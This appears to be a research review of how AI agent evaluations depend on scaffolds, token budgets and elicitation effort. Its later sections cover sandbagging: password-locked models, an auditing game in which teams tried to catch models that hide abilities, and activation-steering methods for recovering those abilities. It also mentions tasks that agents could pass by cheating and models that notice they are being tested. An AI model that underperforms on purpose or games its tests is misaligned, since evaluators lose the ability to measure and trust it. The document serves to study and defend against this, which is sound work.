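Several experiments found no advantage for models running in their own developer's scaffold. In the Shandong experiment, Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three tests in Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On easier tasks it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, which could be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 in DeepSeek's own scaffold and between 19 and 23 in the other three. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models in Codex and two other scaffolds on 58 chains of coding work. None of the models did better than it had in mini-SWE-agent,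 including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in Codex, which is OpenAI's own scaffold.

The BOBA results do support the other half of the idea, that an unfamiliar scaffold can hurt performance. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.3 points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent. The share of chains in which it broke tests it was supposed to leave working was 36% to 62% in the three larger scaffolds, compared with 26% in mini-SWE-agent. But mini-SWE-agent was not built for GLM either, so the cause could be that this model handles complicated scaffolds poorly rather than that it lacks practice with these particular ones.

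METR's comparison provides little evidence about the effect of training in OpenAI's case, because METR ran GPT-5 in Codex and did not test GPT-5-Codex, a variant that it thought might be much better at using that scaffold. METR doubted that the variant would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be substantial.

### The kind of task

A scaffold may also help with one kind of task and hurt with another, so the average hides both effects. Arjmandi's 80 tasks included 61 from the code of real products and 19 from programming contests. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold scored 9.0 points lower than the neutral one on the product code and 23.7 points higher on the contest problems. Because there were about three times as many product tasks, the two effects almost cancelled out, leaving the overall difference of −1.25 points.

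A difference this large between the two kinds of task would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. However, Arjmandi chose this way of dividing the tasks after seeing the data, and calls the difference a pattern for someone else to test. The sample also overrepresents tasks on which Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's scaffold and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's had disagreed in an earlier round. Arjmandi chose to include all of these tasks, so they made up 30% of the sample, compared with 9% of the full set.

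The kind of task may also explain the contradictory results for Opus 4.5. METR's agents work alone from start to finish, while on AgencyBench a simulated user returns unfinished work with a list of unmet requirements. A scaffold that people mostly use interactively, like Claude Code, could well do better on AgencyBench. Nobody has tested this by running both scaffolds with and without the simulated user. With only ten scenarios, noise is also still a plausible explanation.

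Scaffolds matter little on some other kinds of work. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on 400 spreadsheet tasks and ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two of their scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one test and last in the repeat.

### Similar scores at very different costs

Scaffolds that solve the same number of tasks can use very different numbers of tokens. In the Shandong experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in the most expensive scaffold as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in accuracy. For Opus 5.5, the cost difference on the same tasks was under 10%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scaffold's effect on token use also depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold.

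A simple scaffold can use more tokens than a complex one. Mini-SWE-agent adds the fewest instructions to each prompt, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code. It also never shortens the history, so it used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

Vats and Golev report a much larger difference. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold, although their scores were within 8 points of each other. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as Pi.

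The figure of 40 is probably too high. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's reported total works out at about 13,500 tokens per run, or roughly 750 for each of its 18 turns. That is less than the length of mini-SWE-agent's opening instructions alone, before any history is added. OpenCode's total works out at about 26,000 tokens per turn and explicitly includes text that the model had already processed. Goose's total probably omits most of that text, so part of the gap would come from the difference in counting. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds count tokens differently, but say the ratio is sound because both report totals.

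Arjmandi made a similar mistake in the first version of the study. Some scaffolds include repeated text in their count of input tokens and others list it separately, but Arjmandi treated all the counts alike. This overstated the cost of the neutral scaffold by a factor of five to eight. In the corrected version, the neutral scaffold with Opus 4.8 costs 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold. It is still uncertain which of the two costs more, because 58 runs ended without any record of the tokens they had used.

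## How the compute budget changes the measured result

Most agent tests cap the number of tokens a run may use and count a run that reaches the cap as a failure, so the cap can decide the result. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one agent passed 1 of 48 runs at building simulation models because it used up its 115,000 output tokens before it wrote anything. On two of the tasks, doubling the cap raised its passes from 1 of 8 runs to 4 of 4.

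An agent's score at one compute budget is one point on a curve that shows how the score changes with more computation. Researchers call this computation test-time compute, to distinguish it from training compute, and UK AISI calls the curve a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the budget limit, the agent could have scored higher with a larger budget. If it has levelled off, more tokens would probably not have helped in that scaffold, although a better scaffold might have.

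Most token budgets count the history again each time the scaffold resends it, so a million tokens allows less work than it might seem. In one successful run from the power-electronics test, the input grew to 164,000 tokens per request over 153 requests, but the only new part, the latest tool output, was typically about 2,900 tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) weights tokens to account for this. An output token counts twice as much as a new input token, and an input token that the service has already processed and stored counts a tenth as much. Because tests count tokens differently, two tests with the same budget of five million tokens may allow very different amounts of work.

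### Rebuilding the curve from finished runs

Running every task again at ten different budgets would be expensive. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave each run one large budget and rebuilt the curve afterwards. For each run i, let sᵢ be 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it did not, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it had used when it first solved it. The run's score at a smaller cut-off t is then

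Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve is the average of these scores over all runs. A run that had not solved the task by the cut-off counts as a failure at that cut-off, even if it succeeded later.

Suppose an agent makes ten runs with a cap of 50 million tokens. Six succeed, after 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 30 million tokens, and the other four fail. The share of runs that succeed within a given budget is 0% at 1 million tokens, 20% at 2.5 million, 40% at 5 million, 50% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. A tester who set the cap at 2.5 million would have reported a third of the score measured at 50 million.

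The rebuilt curve only approximates what separate tests would show, because an agent that knows it has 2 million tokens may work differently from one that expects 50 million. METR (2026) raises this problem in a review of capability metrics and says the size of the effect is unclear. The effect seems to have been small in the power-electronics test, though the evidence comes from a few dozen runs. The agent passed 4 of 4 runs with the doubled cap although its instructions still gave the old one, and showing it how many tokens remained made no significant difference.

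Reminders to submit also distort the measured result. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noticed that some models' curves jump just before the token cap, because the scaffold tells the agent to submit when it has almost run out of tokens. With a smaller cap, the reminder would have come earlier, so the rebuilt curve probably understates what the agent would have scored at that cap.

Counting unfinished runs as failures is a valid way to measure what an agent achieves within a budget, but not whether it could ever do the task. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats a stopped run as "censored", a term from statistics. This means the tester knows that success would have taken more than the cap, but not how much more, or whether the agent would have succeeded at all.

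### One long run or several short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one run of 10 million tokens or ten runs of 1 million. During a single long run, the agent can explore, notice mistakes and fix them. Short runs give it fresh starts, which help if it tends to commit to a bad idea early, but each run starts without the progress made in earlier ones.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones for six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in a simple ReAct scaffold. They held the total budget fixed and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. With the largest budget for each benchmark, splitting it across ten runs raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions that the agents had to answer without tools. The average rose from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench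 and by less than 3 points on SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath. With smaller budgets, one long run scored higher on Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath. On SWE-bench Pro, ten runs scored higher only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens.

One explanation, from Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, is that successful runs on a given task tend to use similar numbers of tokens. If a task nearly always takes about 20 million tokens, runs of 2 million tokens each will almost always fail, whether there are ten of them or a hundred.

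The largest gain from splitting came on HealthBench, where a language model grades medical advice against checklists written by doctors. The share of conversations above a pass mark rose from 50.1% to 78.4%. Some of this increase is probably luck in the grading, because only the best of ten runs counts and each run is another chance of a generous grade. McFadyen and colleagues found that the grader made large errors in both directions and argue that these cancel out, but they cancel in an average, not when only the best run counts.

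### What UK AISI found at larger budgets

UK AISI first studied compute budgets in its tests of hacking ability. Its March 2026 publication *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes work with Irregular, an AI security company. UK AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens per run, and agents solved about 8% of its tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

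That pattern makes further gains expensive. UK AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings, so another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. A single run still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but a reliable estimate is expensive because it needs many tasks and repeated runs.

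UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found gains in a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. No model later completed all 32 steps with fewer than 30 million tokens.

*More compute, more capability* (UK AISI, 2026) extended the work to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro by about 25%. This is probably a relative increase, not 25 percentage points, because the post's figure for Humanity's Last Exam appears to be relative. The post gives a gain of about 22% on that benchmark with a cap of 5 million tokens, but the experiments it draws on, by McFadyen and colleagues, measured an average gain of only 11.9 points, even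 starting from 64,000 tokens. If the software figure is relative too, the average score rose by about 13 points, from roughly 53% to 66%.

The effect on time horizons was larger. UK AISI calculates time horizons for hacking tasks at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For frontier models, its estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI had earlier explained that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The newer estimate uses a statistical fit with a built-in penalty, which gives a finite time horizon even when a model solves nearly every task, but the result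 then depends partly on the penalty.

The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the time horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, a trend 60% steeper on the usual logarithmic scale would double it every two and a half months. The steeper trend implies that the extra tokens increase newer models' time horizons by a larger factor than older models'. But the 60% figure is uncertain because UK AISI's time horizon measurements are least precise for the newer models.

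Other evidence on whether newer models gain more from larger budgets is mixed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from each tenfold increase on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but found little or no such trend on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Pro and HealthBench. Where newer models did better, they did so mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Reductions in token use were less regular.

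### Why a cap removes the longest tasks first

UK AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 METR software tasks. The relationship is a power law,

tokens = a × (human time)ᵇ,

where a is a constant and the exponent b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. With b = 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens. With b = 0.7 it needs 2^0.7, or about 1.6 times as many.

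Suppose that a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens, and that an agent can solve all five tasks below if it has enough.

| Human time | Tokens needed if b = 1.0 | Tokens needed if b = 0.7 | Result with a cap of 2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.25 million | 0.38 million | Solved |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million | Solved |
| 2 hours | 2 million | 1.6 million | Solved |
| 4 hours | 4 million | 2.6 million | Failed |
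| 8 hours | 8 million | 4.3 million | Failed |

The agent scores 60% and appears unable to do anything that takes a person four hours. With a cap of 10 million tokens, it would score 100%. Every task in this example is within the agent's ability, so a time horizon calculated from the runs with the lower cap would reflect the tester's budget.

An agent's ability, as well as its token budget, limits the length of the tasks it can complete. With a budget 20 times as large, UK AISI's frontier estimate of task length rose only sevenfold, whereas it would have risen at least 20-fold if tokens were the only constraint.

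The law describes a tendency, with a lot of variation around it. UK AISI also gives round numbers of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These rise faster than its own fit allows, because even an exponent of 1 would multiply the tokens by 60 between a minute and an hour, not by 1,000. Claude Mythos Preview is a more serious exception, because it completed all six of the longest hacking tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so the cap did not put those tasks out of its reach. UK AISI accepts that the minimum may fall as models improve, and it has tested the relationship only on hacking and software tasks.

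### When more tokens do not help

On HealthBench, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points, and all six models had levelled off before 16,000. On SWE-bench Pro, going from 16 million tokens to 30 million also added 0.3 points. Terminal-Bench gained 1.3 points from a much smaller increase in budget, from 7.3 million tokens to 10 million. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points.

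METR has found early plateaus on its software tasks. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per run and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code also barely moved when METR raised the budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million. Both models came out in November 2025, and UK AISI dates the new ability to use very large budgets on hacking tasks to the same month. The kind of task therefore explains the difference between METR's and UK AISI's results better than the age of the models does, although the scaffolds also differed.

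Raising the token cap can only help runs that reach it. McFadyen and colleagues let an agent submit up to 999 answers per run, but stopped it when a language model judged that it was repeating itself. In the runs where the agent learned whether each answer was right, about 39% of failed runs on Terminal-Bench reached the token cap, compared with about 1% on SWE-bench Pro. Testers can check their existing results to see how many failed runs reached the cap. If almost none did, raising it will change little unless the agent also gets a reason to keep working.

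HAL varied reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, and found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most comparisons. Using more tokens can therefore do harm, but this doesn't contradict UK AISI's results. A higher cap lets the agent take more steps, whereas higher effort makes each step longer and can leave room for fewer steps under a fixed cap. Higher effort can also raise scores, as in ARC-AGI-3's Standard scaffold, where GPT-6 Astra scored far higher at its highest effort setting than at its low one.

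### Why checking matters

Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work. A coding agent can run its code and fix what fails, but an agent answering a medical question has no similar test, so a longer attempt may only repeat the first answer or replace a good answer with a worse one. UK AISI thinks this explains why the gains are largest in code, hacking and mathematics.

McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback. In half of the runs, the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. In the other half, it learned only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 points without it. (The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which an agent could have solved by trying each option.) On SWE-bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without.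 On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, feedback made no significant difference to whether the agent eventually succeeded.

The agents could run code on both of those benchmarks, so they may already have had most of the feedback they needed. They could also run code on SWE-bench Pro, but its hidden tests sometimes check for requirements that aren't in the task description. An agent that learns its reasonable fix is wrong might then try another interpretation of the request.

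These scores also depend on a generous rule that counts a run as solved if any of its submissions was correct. The curve therefore can't fall, even when an agent abandons a correct answer. When McFadyen and colleagues credited only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench and none on SWE-bench Pro, where agents kept their correct answers.

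### Which budget to use

To measure ordinary use, a test should match the user's conditions: the cap the user would set, one final answer, and no verdicts that the user could not supply. Irregular suggests choosing the cap by cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. The ten imaginary runs from earlier illustrate this measure, if we assume that every failed run continues to the cap.

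| Cap | Runs solved | Tokens used per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 of 10 | 11.8 million |
| 5 million | 4 of 10 | 10.1 million |
| 10 million | 5 of 10 | 13.7 million |
| 50 million | 6 of 10 | 41.4 million |

With a cap of 5 million tokens, the four successful runs use 10.5 million in total and the six failures use 30 million, so the ten runs together use 10.1 million tokens per success. A lower cap stops runs that were about to succeed, and a higher one mostly adds tokens to runs that will still fail. UK AISI recommends that evaluators use the cap with the fewest tokens per success to estimate capability without using too much compute. This cap suits a buyer better than a safety assessor, because in this example it misses two of the six successes.

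A well-funded user might spend as much on an agent as a person would cost, but few benchmarks allow that. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, the blogger joelbkr cites WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. Each problem would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labor, while an agent spends a few dollars at most.

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) measures the budget at which a person and an agent would make equal progress. METR tried this on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents did better than people at small budgets but then stalled, so a larger budget would not have bought them much more progress. The two were level at a budget between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. The apparent progress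 of the two oldest models disappeared when METR re-tested their final code.

Safety assessors who want an upper estimate have to keep raising the budget until the curve levels off. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling,

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call a curve flat if g is below 1. A rise from 60% to 61% over the last doubling gives 1/0.301, or 3.3, so that curve is still climbing. On UK AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still climbing at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

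Tests that use little compute may eventually predict the results of tests that use much more. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, while the full evaluation had five runs on each of 107 tasks, at up to 50 million tokens per run. However, they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is what a safety assessor most needs to know.

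The budget has to stay the same when comparing models over time, which is why UK AISI still reports time horizons at 2.5 million tokens, while stating that they understate what models can do. But one fixed budget can hide improvements that appear only at larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. The AI researcher Noam Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, likewise wants testers to replace single scores with curves that show performance at different budgets. Readers need to know the token limit to make such comparisons, but 42 of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues reviewed that report scores on the benchmarks they studied did not state one.

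## Searching for capability that a plain test misses, and what a failed search shows

A capability curve that has levelled off shows that more tokens alone won't raise an agent's score. The agent may still be failing because a tool is broken, because it gives up too early, or because the model is sandbagging. To learn whether the model could do the task, an evaluator has to look for such causes and remove them.

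### METR's procedure

METR wrote a procedure for this search in March 2024. It aimed to estimate the score a model could reach with a moderate amount of extra work, since somebody may do that work after the test. A thief could fine-tune stolen weights, and the users of a popular model will try far more prompts than any evaluator can. METR also considered that a dishonest developer could adjust a model to fail the tasks in a known evaluation while keeping most of the ability. This is harder to get away with if the evaluators actively try to improve the model's performance.

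The evaluators need development tasks for experimenting and separate, held-out tasks for the final score. The procedure then has six steps.

1. Build a competent agent. At a minimum, fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it a command line, room to reason in writing and a way to handle long histories. If several versions exist, use the one that performs best.
2. Run the agent on the development tasks, read the transcripts of its failures, and sort the failures by how easy they are to fix.
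3. Fix what can be fixed and repeat. Stop after dealing with every major type of failure, or after dealing with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.
4. Run the agent on the held-out tasks, and correct only the failures that have little to do with ability.
5. Check for overfitting and other warning signs, and write down why each imperfect run fell short.
6. Declare that the team knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

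METR sorts failures into three groups. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and a small fix removes it on almost any task. For example, a bug in the scaffold may cut off the task instructions, or the model may stop to wait for a human's approval. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A tradeoff is a failure with an easy fix that could hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might lead to careless mistakes on others.

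On the held-out tasks, evaluators do not correct real failures. When a failure is spurious, they can fix its cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. They can treat tradeoffs the same way, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development tasks and accept the ones that remain.

### Sorting one failed run

Suppose an agent attempts `munge_data`, the data-conversion task, with a budget of 500,000 tokens. It writes a script, sees that it runs without crashing, and submits it with 400,000 tokens left. The agent never compares the output with the expected files, so it doesn't notice that the old dates follow a different pattern, and it fails the task.

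By METR's criteria, the failure looks spurious. An attentive person with no special knowledge of data conversion could spot the mistake and tell the agent to check its work. If the agent also submits too early in other transcripts, and never too late, the mistake is consistent. The fix is also general, because a message that shows the remaining budget and tells the agent to check its answer would help on almost any task.

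The evaluators add the message and rerun the task. If the agent compares the outputs, finds the old dates and corrects the script, the model already had the ability. If it notices the mismatch and studies the example but still can't work out the rule, the early submission had hidden a real failure. If it compares thousands of lines one by one and runs out of tokens, the result is a tradeoff.

An evaluator who counted the first run as a success would have been wrong in the second case. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that the method can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. A score that includes such corrections is partly a forecast of what the agent would do after more work, so it is not strictly a lower bound on the model's ability.

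METR had not confirmed by experiment that the three groups are natural, or that failures in each group respond to fixes as expected. It also had not yet run a full evaluation with this method, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Overfitting and one-sided corrections

The held-out tasks are needed because the setup that scores best in a search may owe part of its score to luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on 50 tasks, and the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task with any of them. The best of the 20 scores will typically be about 63%. On new tasks, the prompt that got that score will score about 50%.

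A development score far above the held-out score is a warning sign that the agent is overfitted to the development tasks, especially if it fails in different ways on the two sets. METR suggests also testing a version that is less closely fitted to those tasks. If that version does better on the held-out tasks, the extra tuning has done harm.

Erratic results are another warning sign. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task, the instructions may be ambiguous, the software may sometimes crash, or a lucky guess may be enough for a high score. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation.

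METR's rules make it easier to raise a score than to lower it. Evaluators may correct any spurious failure, but they should change a task after a suspicious success only if it has a clear bug or a new test with people shows that it is easier than they thought. To exclude a task because the model memorized the answer, they need specific evidence, such as long word-for-word quotations from a known solution. METR worries that a developer testing its own model could otherwise get a low score by dismissing successes as flukes. The same rules would be a poor fit for a buyer, because they tend to produce higher scores than the agent will achieve in ordinary use.

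In the final declaration, evaluators only have to say that they know of no approach that would predictably produce a large improvement. Another team that tried 100 strategies might well find one that helps a lot, and METR does not ask evaluators to rule this out. Ideally, a second team would then try to beat their score.

### What evaluators added in 2025 and 2026

UK AISI adopted its own checklist in July 2025, after finding that elicitation methods were inconsistent and worked poorly when moved to other models and tasks. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the institute asks researchers to measure a baseline, choose the type of analysis in advance, run a small pilot, and record techniques that did not work so that colleagues don't repeat them. The protocol covers prompts, tools and scaffolds, but has little on fine-tuning.

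UK AISI also varies the effort it puts into elicitation to represent different attackers, from a novice with a simple prompt to a skilled group with a multi-agent system. The scores at each level show which attackers could use a capability.

A year later, an international network of government AI institutes published shared advice for outside evaluators. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts that share no tasks:

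- an exploratory set of two to five tasks, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set with 70–80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished.

NAAIMES calls tuning on the tasks used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Setting aside separate tasks for that score avoids this, but leaves a small benchmark with few tasks to score. With 50 tasks, the evaluation set would have 10 to 15, and a score of about 70% on 15 tasks has a margin of error of roughly 23 points. NAAIMES describes this 20 to 30% share as a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks usually matters more.

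Evaluators should also log every change, with its reason and effect, and state whether the model's safeguards were on. A quick comparison with the developer's published scores can reveal that a hosting service is running a degraded copy of the model. Evaluators should report when a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, but a model may notice a test without writing that it has. The document formally excludes tests of agents because scaffolds and test environments raise further problems, though NAAIMES says many of the practices also apply to those tests.

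Some spurious failures come from flawed tasks, so evaluators also have to repair the benchmark. In January 2026, METR announced that it had removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its time-horizon suite and changed the definitions of another 40, almost a third of the suite in total. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that an agent could easily pass by cheating.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and safety margins

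One working setup is enough to prove an ability, so the best score from an honest search is a lower bound on what the model could reach, apart from random variation. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate does not show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

To get an upper bound, an evaluator has to assume that the search found most of what there was to find. Let S be the best score found, C the highest score that any feasible setup could reach, and m a safety margin for the improvements the search missed. The successes show that C ≥ S. The claim that C ≤ S + m depends on how good the search was. If the evaluator regards a score of T as dangerous, the test rules out danger only if

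S + m < T.

Suppose S is 30% and T is 50%. With a margin of 15 points, the model could reach at most 45%, so the evaluator can rule out danger. With a margin of 25 points, it could reach 55%, and the same test results are no longer enough to rule out danger.

Earlier models give some idea of how large m should be, but it depends on which version of the model the search starts from. In METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's fine-tuning added 25 points and METR's later scaffold improvements added 8. An evaluator who tested the raw model and allowed a margin of 8 points would have far underestimated what it could do.

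METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024 and said it could not confidently put an upper limit on their capabilities, even though neither did better than the best public model it had already tested. METR had about ten days, small changes to the scaffold were still improving performance substantially, and roughly 70% of the remaining failures looked spurious.

A METR researcher later explained that the category of spurious failures was broad, and estimated that small amounts of effort could fix about half of those in earlier models. If the same was true of o1-preview, about half of the 70%, or 35% of all its failures, were easy to fix. Even 35% is enough to make the measured score a poor guide to the model's maximum performance, and other people's scaffolds did substantially improve o1-preview's coding after its release.

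More time would have helped, as would better access than outsiders have. If evaluators can fine-tune a model or test a version that never refuses, and users can do neither, a failed search by the evaluators is stronger evidence that users will fail too. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights.

The evaluator also has to choose T before seeing the results, because even a perfect search cannot rule out a dangerous capability if nobody has said what score would be too high. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes Google DeepMind for reporting low scores on hacking tests without saying which scores would have changed its mind. Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous hacking abilities in Claude Opus 4, but the critique found Anthropic's reasoning very unclear.

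### Testing the search on models with a locked ability

Evaluators can check a search method by using it on a model whose hidden ability they already know. They train the model to perform well when its prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. They then try to recover the ability without the password, and compare the resulting score with the model's score when given the password. METR suggested running its whole procedure on such a model to see whether the password lock changed the final score.

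*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) introduced this test for cases where a good prompt is very hard to find. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the ability, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow subject. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and needs no demonstrations, also often worked but was somewhat less reliable.

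*The Elicitation Game* (2025) added a harder kind of lock, called circuit-breaking, which retrains the model's internal representations. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability both from models with the ordinary lock and from circuit-broken models, but steering, which adds a fixed signal to a model's internal activity, failed. When the circuit-broken models had to write code, only fine-tuning worked. The study recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access to do it.

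The difference between multiple-choice questions and coding tasks matters for agents because their work is more like coding. A prompting method that works on multiple-choice questions may miss an ability that takes many correct steps to demonstrate.

### An auditing game

Evaluators don't know whether a new model has hidden capabilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, recreated this uncertainty with two teams from UK AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI, working with Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them behaved oddly, for example by switching languages, which could mislead an investigator. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

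In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the honest models was sandbagging, and the only model it considered fit for release was one of the two sandbaggers.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It now judged two of the five correctly, catching the sandbagger it had wanted to release and clearing one honest model, but it lowered its suspicion of the other sandbagger too much.

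Taylor and colleagues were much better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying which models were hiding them. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagging model to full performance. The second sandbagger underperformed only on hacking puzzles that required tools, and the blue team ran out of time before training it on one of those. Later analysis suggests that this training would have exposed it.

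The same training sometimes raised honest models' scores, so a jump after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was sandbagging. The model may have been unfamiliar with the answer format, for example. A safety assessor who only needs to know the model's capabilities can use the higher score either way. But the cause matters to someone deciding whether to trust the model in other tests.

When Taylor and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations of tasks on which it was not sandbagging, the training did not reveal its hidden ability. This seems to contradict the 2024 finding that demonstrations from a narrow subject are often enough. A likely explanation is that the 2024 models also underperformed on the subject used for training, so the demonstrations corrected their behaviour. Demonstrations can't do this if the model already answers the training questions honestly.

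These results are limited because both final sandbaggers were versions of Llama 3.3 70B and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password lock may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. But a model that reasons about its strategy in writing might be easier to catch. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning, a method that the red team's direct training ruled out.

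### Recovering an ability without retraining

Two experiments from 2026 recovered hidden abilities by changing a model's internal activity while it ran, without altering its weights. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) made three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters underperform on school science questions by prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or circuit-breaking.

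A model processes text in layers, and each layer reads and adds to a running list of numbers, h. Tan and colleagues recorded h on 40 questions when the model was answering honestly and when it was sandbagging. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, scaled to length 1. At one chosen layer, they replaced h with

h + (t − h·v)v,

where h·v measures how far h points in the direction v, and t is the average value of h·v in the honest runs. This resets one component of the model's state to its honest value and leaves the rest alone. According to their theory, the change works only after the last layer that adds to the intention to sandbag and before the layer that settles the answer.

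They measured recovery as

R = (score after the change − sandbagging score) / (honest score − sandbagging score).

If a model scores 90% when honest, 10% when sandbagging and 87% after the change, it has regained 77 of the 80 points it lost, so R is 96%. The median R for the three simpler kinds of lock was also 96%, and Tan and colleagues count the ability as recovered in 28 of 33 runs. The method failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, whose retraining had changed the whole state across many layers. A second method, which replayed the internal activity that the password normally produces, restored the full ability in those models too.

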